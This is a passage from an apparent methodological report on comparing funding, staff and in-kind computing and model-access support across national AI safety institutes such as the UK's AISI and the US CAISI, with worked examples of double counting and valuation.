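Governments announce the same money more than once. AISI's £240 million appeared in the Spending Review in June 2025, in the research plan that October and in DSIT's accounts in July 2026. A tracker that counted each document separately would total £720 million. The £240 million is also part of the £2 billion that Civil Service World reported for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so adding the two figures would count AISI's money twice.

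The £120 million is a single payment that was reported several times. Hürriyet Daily News dated the government's statement to 23 October 2026, the Treasury's release is dated 24 October, and Koopman reported the same sum on 28 October as part of the Budget, noting that ministers had publicised much of the package beforehand.

It can be harder to notice when a new funding commitment includes an older one. The Centre for Future Generations described a commitment to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. If that level was £50 million, adding the later £60 million a year would give £110 million a year for the same period. But the new plan almost certainly replaced the old commitment, since both were for running the same institute in the same years.

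The wording of an announcement can help show whether a sum adds to earlier funding. The Treasury called AISI's £120 million "additional" but the biosecurity programme "new", and "additional" at least suggests there is an earlier amount to look for. DSIT's phrase "continued investment" suggests instead that the money is for work already under way. None of these words is conclusive, and the safest test is to put the old and new sums in a table by year and check whether both could be true at once.

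Adding up announcements can also produce a total that is too low. The £100 million, £240 million and £120 million announced for AISI or its predecessor since 2023 come to £460 million. That sum leaves out all of 2025–26, because the £69 million for that year was never part of a headline total.

### Fixed terms and mismatched stages

An annual figure calculated from a multi-year total applies only to the years the total covers, even though it looks like regular income. Canada's money runs out in March 2029 and AISI's current plan ends in March 2030, so the right entry after those dates is "no plan published". Temporary additions should likewise be left out of later years. IFP's $15 million for CAISI includes a loan that ended with fiscal 2026, so using that figure as the starting point for fiscal 2027 would treat the loan as permanent.

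A funding end date doesn't mean that an institute will close. Congress has never guaranteed CAISI more than a year of money at a time, but has funded it every year since fiscal 2024. A five-year pledge isn't necessarily more secure than an annual appropriation, because a government can cut the later years of a pledge before it has approved them. It makes sense to record the length of each country's funding in a separate column rather than give longer pledges a higher annual figure.

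The last error is to compare one country's pledge with another's actual spending. Suppose two governments each pledge 10 million crowns a year to a new institute, and both institutes spend 7 million in their first year because hiring is slow. Comparing the first government's pledge with the second institute's spending makes the first look 43% more generous, although both pledged and spent the same amounts. This error usually favours the country that publishes less, because a country without published accounts can only be represented by its pledges.

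Even a late revision of a plan can differ from the outturn, the amount actually spent. In its revised budget for 2025–26, DSIT still expected ARIA to receive £183.7 million, almost the same as in the original plan, but the department's accounts later showed that ARIA spent £152 million. AISI's £69.0 million comes from the same table as the ARIA forecast, so it should be labelled "revised plan" until an outturn is available, and compared with other countries' planned budgets for the year, such as the "up to $10 million" for CAISI.

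## Counting staff who are part-time or on loan

When an institute has no published budget, people usually compare staff numbers. These don't have to be converted between currencies, don't depend on when the financial year starts, and appear in speeches and job adverts long before any accounts. But a staff of 30 could be 30 full-time employees, or a few employees and many officials who work there one day a week. The number may also cover only some of an institute's teams.

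### Who pays for each kind of worker

| Kind of worker | Who usually pays | In published counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | The institute or its host body | Yes, unless the count covers only some teams |
| Fixed-term specialists | The institute or its host body, often on a special pay scale | Usually |
| Secondees | The lender, which the institute may repay | Sometimes, often without a label |
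| Part-time academics | The university, the institute or both | Sometimes, often as whole people |
| Contractors | Their own firm, out of the institute's contract budget | Usually not |
| Host staff who give some of their time | The host body, from another budget line | Rarely |

Permanent employees and fixed-term specialists are the easiest to count, because both are on the payroll. They differ mainly in how long they stay. Some AISI staff called their jobs a government "tour of duty", according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and a team on short contracts can shrink quickly without any budget cut. The same article describes AISI's staff as drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but does not specify whether any of them are still on a former employer's payroll.

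Staff on loan are harder to count. When a European government lends an expert to the European Commission, the expert normally remains that government's employee on the same salary, and the Commission pays an allowance. The EU AI Office can therefore gain a specialist for a small part of the full cost. The published totals for the office and its safety unit don't separate seconded experts from the Commission's own staff, so readers can't tell how much of the work national governments are paying for.

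In the United States, IFP suggests that CAISI could borrow people as a stopgap. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university, a state government or some kinds of non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency, and the two sides agree on who pays. Another federal agency can also lend someone on a "non-reimbursable detail" and keep paying their full salary. IFP doesn't estimate how many people CAISI already borrows in these ways. NIST's December 2025 recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits alongside ordinary federal jobs. Of these groups, only the federal employees would appear in NIST's official staff figures.

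Staff can also be lent out. Reuters reported the move of three NIST officials to the White House. If NIST keeps paying them, its staff count will include people who mostly work for someone else.

Most staff counts leave out contractors because an institute buys their work as a service. This spending can be large. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* divides up the $16 million increase that the White House wants for CAISI, with about $5.1 million for the pay and benefits of new employees and another $5.1 million for research contracts and services from outside the government. A staff count would miss all of the second sum, although some of it will buy things other than labour.

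Host-agency staff who help an institute are the least visible group. ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISI had been without a permanent director for months and that the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. That person may spend a few hours a week on CAISI, all of it paid by NIST. NIST's web page for CAISI, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also describes work on guidelines and standards that the centre shares with other NIST staff. In Britain, Jade Leung has a post at both AISI and the AI Taskforce, so adding the two headcounts would count Leung twice.

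### One chart, three staff numbers

Suppose an institute has an organisation chart with 20 names on it. Five are full-time employees. Nine are secondees who each work half the week and whose own agencies pay them. The other six are academics who each give the institute one day a week while their universities pay their salaries. The full-time equivalent is:

(5 × 1) + (9 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.2) = 5 + 4.5 + 1.2 = 10.7

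The institute has a headcount of 20, an FTE of 10.7 and 5 people on its payroll. Suppose a neighbouring country's institute has 12 full-time employees and no other staff. Its headcount is 40% lower, but it has 12% more working time and more than twice as many people on its payroll, so either government could truthfully claim to have the bigger institute.

Japan's institute includes part-timers in its total of about 30 people. Japanese ministries often give an official a second post, so some of the 30 probably also hold a post at another organisation. If 10 of them worked full-time and 20 came in one day a week, the institute would have the equivalent of 14 full-time staff. If nearly all of them worked full-time, it would have close to 30. The government's plan to double the staff is also hard to interpret, because 30 more part-timers would add much less working time than 30 more full-time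 researchers.

British departments publish both measures. DSIT (2026) lists its payroll staff for June 2026 by grade, with headcount and FTE in separate columns. The data cover the whole department, including AISI, which was then one of its directorates, but don't give a separate figure for the institute. A compiler can roughly estimate AISI's FTE by dividing the department's FTE by its headcount and multiplying the result by AISI's headcount. This wouldn't work for the invented institute above, because three-quarters of its people are on loan or part-time and the host's average is a poor guide to their hours.

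Full-time equivalents (FTEs) can also be hard to compare. A full-time week is 40 hours in the US federal government and 35 hours in much of France, so one American FTE can represent 14% more working time than a French one. Start dates matter too, because a full-time employee who joins halfway through the year adds one to the headcount but only half an FTE to the annual total.

NIST's budget request is an example of the second effect. The proposed expansion of CAISI has 34 new positions but only 25 FTE, because NIST assumes that a quarter of the working time will be lost while it fills the jobs. Once the positions have been filled for a full year, they should provide nearly 34 FTE. A tracker that recorded 25 in the first year and 34 in the second would show 36% growth without any new posts. The effect is smaller for NIST's existing AI staff, whose FTE rises from 82 in fiscal 2026 to 86 in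 the baseline for fiscal 2027, while the number of positions stays at 93.

### The latest counts

| Body | Staff | Date | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 | July 2026 | Technical staff only |
| AISI | Roughly 100 | May 2026 | "Employees", in a newspaper |
| AISI | About 200 | March 2026 | All staff, in a report by Japan's institute |
| NIST, all AI work | 82 FTE in 93 positions | Fiscal 2026 | Planned; includes CAISI |
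| EU AI safety unit | Over 40 | Mid-2026 | The unit only |
| EU AI Office | More than 140 | Mid-2026 | The whole office |
| Japan's institute | About 30 | March 2026 | Includes part-timers |
| LNE's AI evaluation team | 15 | 2025 | One of four members of France's INESIA |

DSIT's annual report gives the best official staff figure for AISI, which is over 100 technical staff. When The New York Times wrote that AISI had roughly 100 employees, it was probably using this figure but leaving out the word "technical". A reader who accepted both numbers would conclude that AISI had no policy or operations staff.

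The difference between the figures of 100 and 200 for AISI's staff is harder to explain. IFP assumes one support worker for every 6 to 10 technical staff, which it describes as in line with AISI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. At that ratio, 100 technical staff would have 10 to 17 people in leadership, operations and other support roles, leaving more than 80 of the total of about 200 unexplained. Some of them must be in policy and strategy, which IFP counts separately. There may also be well over 100 technical staff, and the Japanese report may have included secondees or been wrong. Using 200 instead of 100 halves any per-person figure, so AISI's planned £60 million for 2026–27 comes to £300,000 per person instead of £600,000.

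CAISI has no published headcount. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts AISI's staff at more than three times CAISI's. That would mean fewer than 67 people at CAISI if the article counts all of AISI's 200 staff, or fewer than 33 if it counts only 100 technical staff. CAISI's budget gives another rough check. At IFP's figure of $350,000 for the full cost of a technical employee, $10–15 million would pay for 29 to 43 people if CAISI spent all of it on staff. At NIST's average spending per FTE on AI work, which includes more contracts and grants, CAISI's $11 million base would support only about 17 FTE. A fair entry is "not published, probably a few dozen". That estimate may already be out of date, since ABC News reported departures.

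These counts make the 2024 CSIS estimate largely out of date. It put the more established institutes at 20 to 30 staff, most of them technical experts. Japan's institute is still at the top of that range, the EU's safety unit is somewhat above it and AISI is far above it. The estimate was probably already too low for AISI's whole staff when CSIS published it in October 2024. Axel Voss put that staff at more than 150 a few months later, and an institute is unlikely to grow fivefold in that time. The estimate may have been closer to the size of AISI's technical team at an earlier date. It is useful as a historical record, but if a table compared it with a 2026 count, some of the apparent growth would come from a change in definition.

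### Putting a value on borrowed staff

A secondee whose own employer keeps paying the salary is an in-kind contribution to the institute. The usual way to estimate its value is:

imputed cost = FTE × (annual salary + overheads)

The overheads should include only what the lender pays, such as pension contributions and health insurance. The borrowing institute normally provides the desk, computer and office, which are already in its accounts.

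Suppose that everyone at the invented institute earns 100,000 crowns a year, that pensions and insurance add 35,000, and that workplace costs add another 45,000. The nine secondees supply 4.5 FTE, so their imputed cost is 4.5 × 135,000, or 607,500 crowns. The academics' 1.2 FTE adds 162,000. The imputed cost of the borrowed staff is therefore 769,500 crowns, more than the 675,000 that the institute spends on pay and benefits for its five employees. Using the full 180,000 crowns per FTE would overstate the contribution by 256,500 crowns, because the institute has already paid the borrowed staff's workplace costs.

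A similar calculation is possible for a loan to CAISI, using American figures. NIST expects benefits to add about 37% to the salaries of new CAISI staff. At that rate, a full-time specialist on a salary of $143,913 would cost the lending agency about $197,000 a year. IFP's multiplier of 1.8 would give $259,000, but it includes running costs, most of which CAISI would pay, so the lower figure is the better estimate of what a non-reimbursable detail is worth.

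Borrowed staff are easy to count twice, once at the lender and once at the institute. Suppose an intelligence agency supplies four of the nine half-time secondees. These 2 FTE cost the agency 270,000 crowns, which it reports as part of its own spending on AI safety. A wide-scope total that includes the agency's spending already contains that sum, so adding the secondees' imputed value to the institute's budget would count it again. The cost should stay with the lender in a wide-scope total, but it can go in a separate column next to the institute's cash in a core-scope table.

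If the institute repays the agency all 270,000 crowns, the payment is already in the institute's budget and there is no in-kind contribution to estimate. The agency's accounts still show the salaries, so a wide-scope total has to subtract the repayment. If the institute repays 60%, it has paid 162,000 crowns in cash and received 108,000 in kind.

Staff on loan between governments can be counted twice. The salary of a Danish expert on loan to the EU AI Office could appear both as Danish spending on AI safety and as an imputed contribution to the EU. As with international grants, the cost belongs under the government that pays it.

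Staff on loan from companies can be valued at the company's salary or at the institute's. Many people at AISI gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times. If a company lent AISI someone who earned $2 million a year, half of that person's time would be worth at least $1 million at the company's rate, but less than $100,000 at the top of AISI's normal salary scale. The company's rate measures what the company gives up, but the institute's rate is better for comparing institutes because it estimates what a similar employee would have cost the government. Technical support that companies provide from their own offices isn't a secondment and should be counted with computing power and model access.

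### Why equal teams cost different amounts

Governments often can't hire AI specialists on ordinary civil service pay, so institutes use allowances, special pay bands or exemptions from the normal limits. Two institutes with the same number of staff can then have quite different wage bills.

| Pay figure | Annual salary |
|---|---|
| Most technical posts in CAISI's planned expansion | $143,913 |
| Senior technical posts in the same plan | $169,279 |
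| IFP's assumption for CAISI | $195,200 |
| Highest AISI pay below senior leaders | £145,000, about $195,000 |

The figures in the last two rows are nearly equal, but AISI's £145,000 is a maximum that many of its staff don't earn, while IFP uses $195,200 as the midpoint for a technical employee. Multiplying AISI's headcount by £145,000 would overstate its wage bill, and including policy and operations staff in the headcount would make the error worse.

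IFP's figure is the top of the highest ordinary grade on the main federal pay scale, and IFP argues that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with companies. The 29 technical posts in NIST's plan have an average salary of about $153,000. At that average, salaries for a team of 30 would cost $4.6 million a year, compared with $5.9 million for the same team at IFP's rate. If overheads rose in proportion, the gap would be about $2.3 million, nearly a quarter of what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

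Job adverts can mislead anyone who uses them to estimate pay. The AI Security Institute (AISI) splits technical salaries into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which it says is part of normal pay. Anyone who counted only the base salary would underestimate what AISI's specialists cost. Using one salary for all staff can also distort estimates. IFP applies $195,200 to everyone and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior technical hires. In NIST's plan, an administrative post pays $77,771, about 40% of IFP's figure.

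A bigger wage bill may reflect better researchers or only a more expensive city. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. If they are right, AISI's pay understates the market value of its staff, which is another reason not to treat a team's cost as a measure of its skill.

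### Technical staff as a measure of capacity

One response to these problems with budgets is to count full-time-equivalent (FTE) technical staff instead, on the grounds that specialists do the work of testing AI models. Canada's grants to outside researchers, Singapore's setup grant, unspent money and generous pay scales wouldn't inflate a count of in-house technical staff. The count would also include secondees, whose work a cash budget leaves out.

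Staff counts are hard to compare partly because it is unclear which posts are technical. CAISI's planned 34 posts include 29 that look technical, but three of those are for IT specialists, who might build tests or maintain the computers. The job title doesn't show which, because NIST has advertised for an AI research scientist under the official title of IT specialist. AISI has recruited a workplace technology engineer for its operations directorate, a job that only some people would count as technical. Three posts make little difference to AISI's total but could be a tenth of a smaller institute's team.

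Institutes also spend money on things other than staff. Pay and benefits make up only 32% of the proposed increase for CAISI, and most of the rest is for contracts, equipment, communications and grants. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff but almost six times its funding. The funding ratio seems to use the $15 million figure for CAISI, which includes its loan. If so, AISI may have up to twice as much money per person. Counting only staff would hide that difference, although some of the extra money goes to grants and doesn't help AISI's own researchers run tests.

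FTE also doesn't measure skill or results. CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, though it has kept testing models. In its budget request, NIST measures CAISI's progress by the number of reports it publishes on advanced models. The target for 2027 is eight if Congress approves the increase and four if it doesn't. A team that tests models but keeps the results inside government would show no progress by that measure, even though its technical FTE would be the same.

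Technical FTE is therefore the better measure of how much testing an institute can do itself, while money better measures how much a government is paying for AI safety work overall. Technical FTE figures are mostly unavailable at present because AISI, CAISI and Japan's institute don't publish them. Until they do, a comparison can give the headcount with its date and scope, add an FTE range where working hours are roughly known, and mark FTE as "not published" where they aren't.

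## Valuing computing power and model access that the institute does not pay for

Besides staff, an institute needs computing power and access to the models it tests. It may buy these or get them free from another public body or an AI company. Anything it gets free doesn't appear in its accounts, so two institutes with equal budgets and equally large technical teams can differ a lot in how much testing they can do.

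### Why testing needs computing power

An AI model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers run each task repeatedly. If the true success rate is *p* and they make *n* attempts, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that succeeds half the time, 100 attempts give a margin of about 10 percentage points, and 400 attempts give about 5. This becomes expensive when each attempt involves hours of work by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running attempts where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

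What an institute needs depends on the kind of model it is testing. The best-known commercial models run on machines that their developers own or rent, so testers need paid use, free credits or special access. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), an institute can run and modify the model on any suitable chips. A national supercomputer is useful for this and for in-house research, but it can't run a model whose weights the developer keeps private.

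An institute can get computing power and access in four ways:

| Route | Who bears the cost | Does it show in the institute's budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying cloud computing or model use | The institute or its host body | Yes, though often inside a broader line |
| Using a national supercomputer | The body that funds the machine | Usually not |
| Receiving credits from a developer or cloud company | The company | No |
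| Free access to a model before its release | The developer | No |

Even the computing that an institute buys can be hard to isolate in its budget. AISI's row in DSIT's research plan, for example, does not list computing separately. If AISI bought £10 million of computing and another institute got the same amount free, AISI's budget would look £10 million larger, although both could run the same tests.

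### AISI's share of the national machines

The UK's AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded supercomputers for AI work. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* (2025). The other machine, at Cambridge, is listed as Dawn in a minister's answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but as Zenith in the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. A list of machines therefore needs a date too.

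Williams and Alam's *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (2024), a set of slides from the Bristol team, listed AISI as having its own capacity on Isambard-AI, separate from the government's allocation schemes and the university's share. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed AISI a dedicated track on the AI Research Resource and let it decide how to use its capacity. Neither document gives the size of AISI's share.

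The only public figure, the £1.5 billion that AISI's website gives for the facilities, is no substitute and looks out of date. The website lists it beside £66 million in yearly funding, the plan for 2025–26, and links it to an "exascale" programme, meaning machines that can do a quintillion calculations a second. The government shelved its planned exascale machine in Edinburgh in August 2024, then committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer there in June 2025. DSIT puts funding for public computing at up to £2 billion by 2030, including over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold. Much of that money is for capacity that didn't yet exist when DSIT published the roadmap.

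A more useful estimate starts from the machine's capacity. If all 5,444 of Isambard-AI's chips ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would provide about 47.7 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). If AISI had a tenth of that (an invented share), its 4.8 million GPU-hours would be worth about $4.8 million at $1 an hour and $19 million at $4. At $1.33 to the pound, this is £3.6–14 million, or 6% to 24% of AISI's planned £60 million for 2026–27. That would add substantially to its resources, but even the higher value is only about 1% of £1.5 billion.

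Awards to other users also give a sense of scale. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers research projects between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. The largest award is about 3% of the machine's yearly capacity, or 160 chips running constantly for a year. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI Unit can get up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. AISI's track is probably larger than a single project's award, but that is a guess.

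### Whose accounts carry the machines

In the February answer, the minister described the AI Research Resource as free for public sector organisations, so AISI's use of it should not reduce the institute's cash budget. DSIT has funded the resource, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, manages access. Some of the cost is in UKRI's own AI strategy, which includes up to £250 million for more cloud capacity.

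DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 describe AISI's £240 million and the £1 billion expansion of the AI Research Resource as separate commitments. A compiler can add the two only when measuring British spending on AI more broadly, since most of the expansion is unrelated to safety. If that broader total includes a share of the Resource's machines, the compiler shouldn't count that share again as a gift to AISI.

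Since the break-up of DSIT, the institute and the machines it uses may end up in different departments' accounts, so anyone searching the Cabinet Office's spending could miss the computing costs altogether.

Free computing time can also be mistaken for a cash grant. UKRI publishes its offer of GPU-hours as a "funding opportunity", although, according to the notice, it provides no funding. A tracker that collects such notices automatically could record the award as money.

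### What CAISI can draw on

The US government does not appear to have published a comparable guarantee for CAISI. The Department of Energy owns the country's most powerful public supercomputers, which are at its national laboratories. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks. The institute that is now CAISI chaired it, and the members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. If a laboratory runs a test for the taskforce on its own machine and doesn't charge for it, the cost stays in the Energy Department's accounts.

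Membership of a taskforce isn't an allocation of computing time, though, so there is nothing to price. The National Science Foundation also leads a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, but this offers computing time mainly to outside researchers and teachers, so its total value can't be used to estimate what CAISI gets.

For now, the entry for CAISI's free computing should be "not found", since the centre may have arrangements that nobody has published.

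### The AI Biosecurity Lab's £300 million

The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab shows how easily support from companies can end up in a headline figure. The lab will be an independent non-profit, not part of AISI, and will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In its summary, Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". The text below divides up the sum:

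| Source | Stated value | What the lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million | Public money |
| OpenAI | £100 million | Computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million | Model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | None | Research partnerships and possible model access |
| Basecamp Research | None | Access to its biology models, and expertise |

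Only a third of the £300 million is public money. The other £200 million combines credits, which a company can value from its own price list, with access and technical support, which are much harder to value. The Cabinet Office does not value these separately or explain how the companies reached their figures. In its own announcement the same day, HM Treasury described the whole £200 million as "AI model credits".

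The £300 million total also excludes contributions from Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, which are offering some of the same kinds of help as OpenAI and Anthropic but without a stated value. If Google DeepMind had announced a value of £50 million for its contribution, the lab's headline figure would have been £350 million, even though the lab would have received nothing more.

News outlets handled the sum in different ways:

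- Moon (2026), in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, put only the public money in the headline, converted to dollars.
- Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, also used the public money and explained that the companies' share "is not cash". Stan noted that the announcement gave no period for the £100 million.
- 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室 OpenAI、Anthropic提供最高2亿英镑模型额度* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a Bloomberg report, put both sums in the headline but kept them apart, as £100 million in public money and up to £200 million in model credits.
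- Tech.eu's *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026) gave no sum in the headline, and its summary describes the lab as receiving "funding" from the government, OpenAI and Anthropic alike.

Three of the four separated public money from company support more clearly than the government's own summary did. Tech.eu's use of the word "funding" in its summary is the most likely to mislead anyone compiling figures, because a reader who then finds the £300 million elsewhere has no reason to suspect that two-thirds of it isn't money.

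A fair comparison would give the lab its own row, separate from AISI's, with "£100 million in public money, period not stated" in one column and "up to £200 million in credits, access and support, companies' own valuation" in another.

### Nvidia's pledge and the wrong recipient

Ten days before the government announced the lab, the chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power worth $250 million for AI safety research in the UK. *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026) reported that the company would provide $50 million a year for five years to support academic laboratories. Researchers will use the computing power through Nvidia's partner cloud companies in the UK, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026), an article in Imperial College London's student newspaper.

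Other headlines and summaries made the pledge sound like cash. Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026) called it an investment, as did the summary of trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026), an Austrian agency report. The Austrian summary adds that Nvidia is supporting AISI, but the article itself says the computing power is for British experts and mentions AISI only as a respected institute in the field.

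Someone who relied on the summary could add $250 million (about £188 million) to AISI's figures. That is more than three-quarters of the £240 million the government planned for the institute over four years. AISI may well benefit from the academics' work, but it doesn't control the computing time.

Companies can also give credits to researchers through an institute's own programme. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that when AISI launched the Alignment Project, the offer to researchers included £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. The UK government invited other partners to contribute grants, cloud computing or venture capital for start-ups. A total for the project can therefore combine cash grants, credits and private investments made for a return. Neither the cash grants nor the credits pay for AISI's own tests.

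### Access before release

Early access to an unreleased model is probably the most valuable thing a developer can give an institute, and the hardest to price, because a model that isn't on sale has no list price. An institute may also get things that customers can't buy, such as a version without the usual safeguards or information on how the developer built the model.

DSIT reports that AISI has secured access agreements with the major developers. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Since both institutes have had this kind of access, omitting its value from both budgets distorts a comparison less than omitting it from only one.

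The terms of access are more informative than an invented price, because an institute can test a model more thoroughly in two weeks before its release than in two days. Anyone compiling a comparison can record which developers provide access, how long before release it starts, and whether the institute can test the model without safeguards. Many of these terms are confidential, so the entry will often show only that the institute has access, with a source.

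### Four ways to value free support

**List price** is what an ordinary customer would pay. It is the easiest value to check, and it can be applied to all institutes in the same way. But large customers often negotiate discounts, so an institute that bought the same amount might pay much less. List prices also change quickly. If a developer halves its prices, $10 million in unused credits buys twice as many tests, although the entry in the table stays the same.

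**The supplier's marginal cost** is the extra cost of providing the support, such as the electricity to run the chips. It is the best measure of what a company gives up, and can be far below the list price if the chips would otherwise be idle. If the company is short of chips, the cost also includes the sales it loses by serving the institute, and can approach the list price. Companies rarely publish these figures.

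For a public machine, one can instead roughly calculate the average cost. The government spent about £300 million on the first phase of the AI Research Resource, which included Dawn as well as Isambard-AI. If all of it had gone on Isambard-AI and the machine lasted five years, the cost would be £60 million a year. Dividing that by 47.7 million GPU-hours a year gives £1.26, or about $1.70, per GPU-hour. If the chips were in use only 80% of the time, the cost would be about $2.10. Including Dawn's share makes these figures too high, while any electricity and staff costs outside the £300 million would make them too low.

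Support can be valued at the cost of **what the institute would otherwise have bought**, which is the amount the support frees up in its own budget. This method suits a comparison of institutes' resources, for the same reason that the institute's pay scale is better than a company's for valuing staff on loan. However, nobody can observe what the institute would have done without the support. A poor institute might have bought nothing, in which case the method would give a value of zero to support that made all of its testing possible.

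Physical units, such as GPU-hours, measure computing without putting a price on it. GPU-hours can be added up across machines, but chips differ in speed, so an hour on Isambard-AI isn't equal to an hour on the Cambridge machine unless their chips perform similarly. GPU-hours also don't suit credits for a developer's model, which are better measured by the number of test runs or the amount of text the model processes.

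Suppose a developer gives an institute credits with a list price of $10 million, and the institute uses $6 million of them before they expire. Providing that use costs the developer $2 million. Without the credits, the institute would have bought $3 million of model use.

| Basis | Value of the support |
|---|---|
| List price of the offer | $10 million |
| List price of what the institute used | $6 million |
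| What the institute would otherwise have bought | $3 million |
| Developer's marginal cost | $2 million |

A press release would almost certainly use the $10 million figure. The $6 million figure is better for comparing testing capacity in a given year, because unused credits weren't used to run any tests. The gap between the two figures corresponds to the gap between pledged and actual spending in a cash budget, and the words "up to" in the biosecurity lab's announcement suggest that it could be large.

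### How official statistics treat support in kind

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* is the international standard for statistics on research spending. It bases these statistics on reports of spending from the organisations that carry out the research, including their spending on equipment. It counts a machine's full price when the organisation buys it and leaves out depreciation, the loss of value as equipment ages. The purchase of Isambard-AI would therefore appear once, most likely as the University of Bristol's spending with government money, and AISI's later use of the machine would not add to the total.

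But the manual's 2002 edition told statisticians to estimate the current value of any significant non-monetary transfer, such as equipment or staff on loan. It suggested using market value for premises that a research organisation occupies free of charge, and warned against counting the cost for both the supplier and the user. The current edition, from 2015, also separates an organisation's own research spending from the sources of its funds, which helps to avoid such double counting.

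Accounting rules are less consistent. Since a change in 2018, American federal standards have let most agencies leave out of their accounts any services that other agencies provide free, apart from a few items such as some staff benefits and legal settlements. NIST's accounts therefore wouldn't have to show the value of free time on an Energy Department machine. British charities, by contrast, normally record donated services at the price they would have paid for an equivalent on the open market. If the AI Biosecurity Lab registers as a charity, its accounts may include a more careful valuation of the credits than the £200 million in the announcement.

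British subsidy law could provide another official value for computing time. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that access to the AI Research Resource must comply with the Subsidy Control Act 2022, and that one route offers small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours. To check whether free computing time counts as a subsidy, and how large it is, officials need to put a price on it. If they published an hourly rate, a compiler could apply it to AISI's hours too.

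### A cash budget of $10 million and 1,000 free chips

Suppose an institute has a cash budget of $10 million and free use of 1,000 chips for a year. That gives it 1,000 × 8,760, or 8.76 million chip-hours. The value of this time depends on the hourly price:

| Price per chip-hour | Value of free computing | Cash plus computing | Computing as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $8.8 million | $18.8 million | 47% |
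| $2 | $17.5 million | $27.5 million | 64% |
| $4 | $35.0 million | $45.0 million | 78% |

Suppose that a neighbouring institute has $20 million in cash and no free computing. It is ahead if computing is valued at $1 an hour and far behind at $4. The two institutes are level at about $1.14, so a small change in the assumed price can reverse the ranking even though the number of chips and both cash budgets stay the same.

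The total also depends on how much the institute uses the chips. If they were busy only 60% of the time, the institute used about 5.3 million chip-hours, worth $5.3 million to $21 million. The total would then be $15.3 million to $31 million, compared with $18.8 million to $45 million if all the chips ran constantly. An institute may have good reasons to keep some chips idle for urgent tests, so a table can list both the hours available and the hours used.

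### Why a separate column is better

A comparison should list free computing and model access in a separate column from cash, mainly because, as the example shows, an assumed price can decide the ranking, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell. A separate column lets readers apply their own price, or ignore the estimate if they want to know only what a legislature approved.

Cash is also more flexible than credits. An institute can use cash to hire a biologist, rent an office or buy time on any company's models, but it can't use OpenAI credits to pay a salary or test Anthropic's models. Counting $10 million in credits as equal to $10 million in cash would overstate what the institute can do with the credits.

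Support from developers raises a further problem because the institute tests their models. A company could reduce its support after an unfavourable result, and even if it never does, an institute that depends on free credits is in a weaker position than one that pays for what it uses. Adding the credits to the budget would hide this dependence and make the institute look better funded the more it relied on these companies.

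There is still a good case for including the support in the total. Leaving it out makes an institute that buys its own computing look better funded than an equally capable one that gets it free. It also understates how much governments spend on testing when they invest heavily in shared machines. The full cost of a country's AI testing includes these resources, and the *Frascati Manual*'s approach to large transfers in kind supports counting them.

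These arguments are strongest for public machines, where it is possible to find out how many hours an institute used and taxpayers bear the cost. A table can then show a second total next to the cash figure, given as a range, with the hours and prices used to calculate it. The case is weaker for company credits and weakest for early access, where the stated value may have little basis beyond a press release. When one institute publishes what it spends on computing, another option is to subtract that amount and compare both institutes on cash for everything else.

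None of this is possible yet for AISI and CAISI, because the published information is too thin to put a price on:

| Body | Computing time | Company credits | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, size not published | Not found for its own tests; £5 million for Alignment Project researchers | Yes, from the major developers |
| CAISI | Not found | Not found | Yes, under agreements from 2024 onwards |
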